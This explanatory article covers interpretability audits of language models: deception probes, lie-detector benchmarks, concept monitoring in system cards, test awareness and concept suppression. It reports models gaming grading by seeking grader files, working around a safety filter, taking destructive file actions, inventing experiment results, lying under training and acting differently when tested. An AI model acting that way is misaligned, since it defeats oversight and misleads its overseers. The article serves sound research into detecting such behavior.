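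Before citing an inactive unit as evidence that a concept is absent, an auditor should show that the unit activates when the concept is present in similar circumstances. For deception, this requires known examples of a model deceiving someone, and researchers disagree about what counts as one.

### What counts as deception

Deception matters to auditors because it can undermine their other tests. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, nobody can trust evaluations to reveal how a model is really disposed to act.

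Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A false statement alone does not show strategic deception. They describe three ways a "deceptive" label can be wrong.

Misleading behavior may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not aim to make Alice believe anything.

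The model may be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also narrated the agent's rigid posture and rush of adrenaline, as in a novel. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

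The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop roleplaying after a MASK prompt, it almost always dropped the character and identified itself correctly. But when they had told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

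They conclude that the lack of clear examples is the main obstacle to progress, though they think it can be overcome. Until it is, a high score for a "deception" unit may mean only that the unit detects roleplay or contradictions between answers.

### How well lie detectors work

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. Another language model then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% of the labels in cases where a model might be favoring its own earlier output.

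Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Training on false denials of one ability helped the models detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help them detect lies in roleplay. Superficial resemblance between types of lie predicted this transfer better than the researchers' categories did, which they suggest may be because the categories don't match what models represent. These detectors are fine-tuned models rather than probes, so the results are more direct evidence about the labels than about labeled units.

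In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes directly. They first told or pressured 31 models to lie on questions the models could answer correctly. They then trained 13 versions of Qwen models to hide something. Some, for example, drew on a user's gender in their answers but denied knowing it. These models' written reasoning mentioned the secret, which is evidence that they were not simply mistaken.

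Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. For the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained lies, only the detector that reads the reasoning did well. The last column below assumes that 10% of answers are lies and that each detector is equally good at catching lies and passing honest answers:

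| Detector | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Chance of a lie when the detector is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from earlier work by Apollo Research | 0.52 | 9.3% |
| Probe that reads activations after the question "did you lie?" | 0.65 | 5.6% |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 | 10.0% |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 | 2.4% |

The detector that reads the model's reasoning had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies. The "did you lie?" probe worked well when a prompt told a model to keep the user's gender secret but failed when the model had been trained to do so, so the training, rather than the subject of the lie, caused the failure.

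Cooney and colleagues also point out that testing lie detectors is circular, because showing that a test model is lying requires showing that it believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Tests can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in some setting, and detectors may do worse on other lies. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other tools.

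### Concept probes in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, describes searching training transcripts for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, awareness of being tested and distress. Anthropic used pairs of contrasting examples to find units in a sparse autoencoder that matched each concept. It flagged a transcript if a unit's highest value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying ones.

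In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" unit was active while the model searched for files that showed how its work would be graded. In another, a unit for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them. The method is good at finding episodes like these, but it can't show how many it missed, because people read only flagged transcripts. The cut-off also guarantees that about 1% of ordinary transcripts are flagged for each concept, so a flag shows that a value is unusual, not that the concept is present.

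In a separate case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add it. Units for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. A second tool, which turns activations into sentences, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the units tracked the model's getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. From the labels alone, an auditor might have reported an intent to deceive. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that another model, Mythos 5, was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. That claim needs stronger evidence than a claim that units with names like "policy violation" were active.

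Anthropic also tested which directions affect destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. It cut real transcripts off just before such an action, changed the activations and let an early version of the model continue. Directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and directions for negative emotions made them less likely. Units for transgressive actions promoted destructive actions in some contexts and prevented them in others, apparently by drawing attention to the transgression. Suppressing units labeled "transgression" to make the model safer could therefore make destructive actions more likely.

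These emotion directions come from stories in which characters feel the emotion, and readings along them depend on context. *Fable and Mythos model welfare*, a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5. When the question was introduced as coming from the company's model welfare team, readings for joy and tranquility rose and those for sadness and fear fell. A single reading is therefore poor evidence of any lasting state.

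### Awareness of being tested

Models may behave better when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that test awareness was detected in the model's internals in about 29% of scenarios, and suggests that the model's behavior in the other 71% is more reliable. This treats inactive units as evidence that the model did not recognize the test. If the tools caught only 60% of cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 48%, and the model would have recognized the test in about 27% of the scenarios where the tools detected no awareness.

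Detecting test awareness in a model's internals also doesn't show that it affects behavior. Anthropic reports that the internals of another model, Sonnet 5, largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on the model's behavior.

Anthropic has also tried suppressing test awareness. In the results thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this made that model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case suppression would also make it worse at recognizing misuse in real conversations. thezvi remarks that finding out which is right shouldn't be very hard. One way would be to apply the same edit while the model responds to misuse attempts from real users. If it becomes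 more cooperative even where it had shown no sign of suspecting a test, the direction probably also carries information about misuse.

One label can also cover two different things. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies a model trained to behave differently during tests, and splits its test-awareness direction into one for recognizing the situation and another for choosing how to act. An auditor who suppresses the combined direction can't tell which of the two changed the behavior.

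By September 2026, Anthropic was also using a method without a fixed list of concepts. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a tool describes activations in ordinary sentences, and Claude looks for places where the descriptions differ from what the model wrote. In one session, the model claimed that a game strategy had won "in my runs", though it could not run the game. The tool described the model as inventing the experiment. This method can reveal things nobody thought to list, but Anthropic warned in the earlier card that such tools can make up details. Free descriptions are also harder to score for accuracy than yes-or-no labels.

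### Guide Labs' audit-and-suppress demonstration

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses the concepts in Steerling-8B both to explain harmful answers and to prevent them. The audit identifies the concepts active during a harmful answer and searches 11 billion chunks of training text for passages with a similar meaning. To prevent such answers, the paper either suppresses those concepts or replaces the model's concept values with those of a refusal, "I cannot help with that."

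Guide Labs tested this on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard dataset. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this is a bigger effect than fine-tuning a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples. It also says that it has only begun to test how reliable the method is, that the results depend on the quality of the concepts, and that it focused on safety rather than broader abilities.

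Suppression substantially reduced the harmful answers without retraining, but more than a third of them remained. The comparison with fine-tuning involves two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

The result is weaker evidence about what caused the harmful answers. Copying the concept values of a refusal could also make the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, so a refusal doesn't show that a harmful concept caused the original answer. Guide Labs gives one figure for both kinds of fix, so the effect of suppression alone is unclear. Suppressing the same number of unrelated concepts would show whether the choice of concepts mattered, and testing harmless prompts would show how often the method blocks good answers.

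The search for training passages has a similar weakness, because a passage can resemble an answer without having influenced it, and the model may have learned the same thing from many other passages. To show influence, an auditor would need to train the model without the passage, or have a good estimate of what that would do.

### The case for a fixed list

Despite these errors, labeled units are useful for an audit because the auditor can choose the concepts before seeing any results, which limits the temptation to search for an alarming one. Suppose each unit flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, independently of the others. With ten units chosen in advance, about 10% of ordinary transcripts get at least one flag. With 1,000 units, nearly every ordinary transcript does, so anyone who searches a large dictionary afterward can almost always find something suspicious. The same problem affects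 labeled dictionaries, so an auditor of Steerling-8B would need to choose a few of its 33,732 known concepts in advance.

A fixed vocabulary also lets auditors compare models. If two models both have a unit for "deception", an auditor can run them on the same labeled texts and compare how often each unit misses deception or falsely detects it. This test is needed because two units with the same name may cover different cases.

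Hopkins and colleagues published their data, so outsiders can check the labels too. For example, anyone can dispute whether a model is lying when it copies a marked answer and then gives a different reason for choosing it. Public examples make such disagreements easier to settle.

The main disadvantage of a shared list is that everyone who uses it repeats its mistakes. If the examples of deception are mostly roleplay, every model audited with them gets a misleading result, and agreement between the audits makes that result look more reliable. Developers can also train against a public list, and training a model to keep a unit off may change the unit without changing the behavior. Anthropic says it never used the units in its search as a direct training signal.

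These problems matter less when auditors use labeled units to decide what to examine, because a false alarm only means that someone reads a transcript unnecessarily. But if auditors declare a model safe because the units are inactive, a miss can leave a serious problem undiscovered, and the tests of lie detectors suggest that they often miss trained deception. An auditor should also check whether using the units with the text works better than reading the text alone. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) makes this comparison by measuring how much a monitor improves when it has access to a probe.

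### What an audit report should state

An audit report should say which of the four claims it makes and list every unit the auditor tested, including those that failed or stayed off. It should also give the following information, shown here with possible entries for the hiring model:

| Item | What to report | Possible entry for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Who or what applied them, to which texts, and how often independent labelers agree | A language model labeled 5,000 applications for "sports", and people agreed with 91% of a sample |
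| Controls | Results for arbitrary labels and for a classifier that sees only the text | The unit detects "sports" with 94% accuracy, compared with 58% for arbitrary labels and 92% from the text alone |
| Leakage test | Whether the unit's value depends on anything else among inputs with the same label | Among applicants labeled "sports", the unit averages 0.86 for men and 0.63 for women |
| Intervention results | Effects of editing the unit and the input, with comparison edits | Changing gendered words moves the unit by 0.22 on average, and changing other details moves it by 0.02 |
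| Share left unexplained | How much of the output comes from unlabeled parts, and how much of a unit's effect its label does not explain | No part of the score is unlabeled, but the sports label explains none of the gap between applicants who share it |
| Behavior on new data | Results on inputs that differ from those used to fit or choose the units | The gap is about the same for applications from another country |
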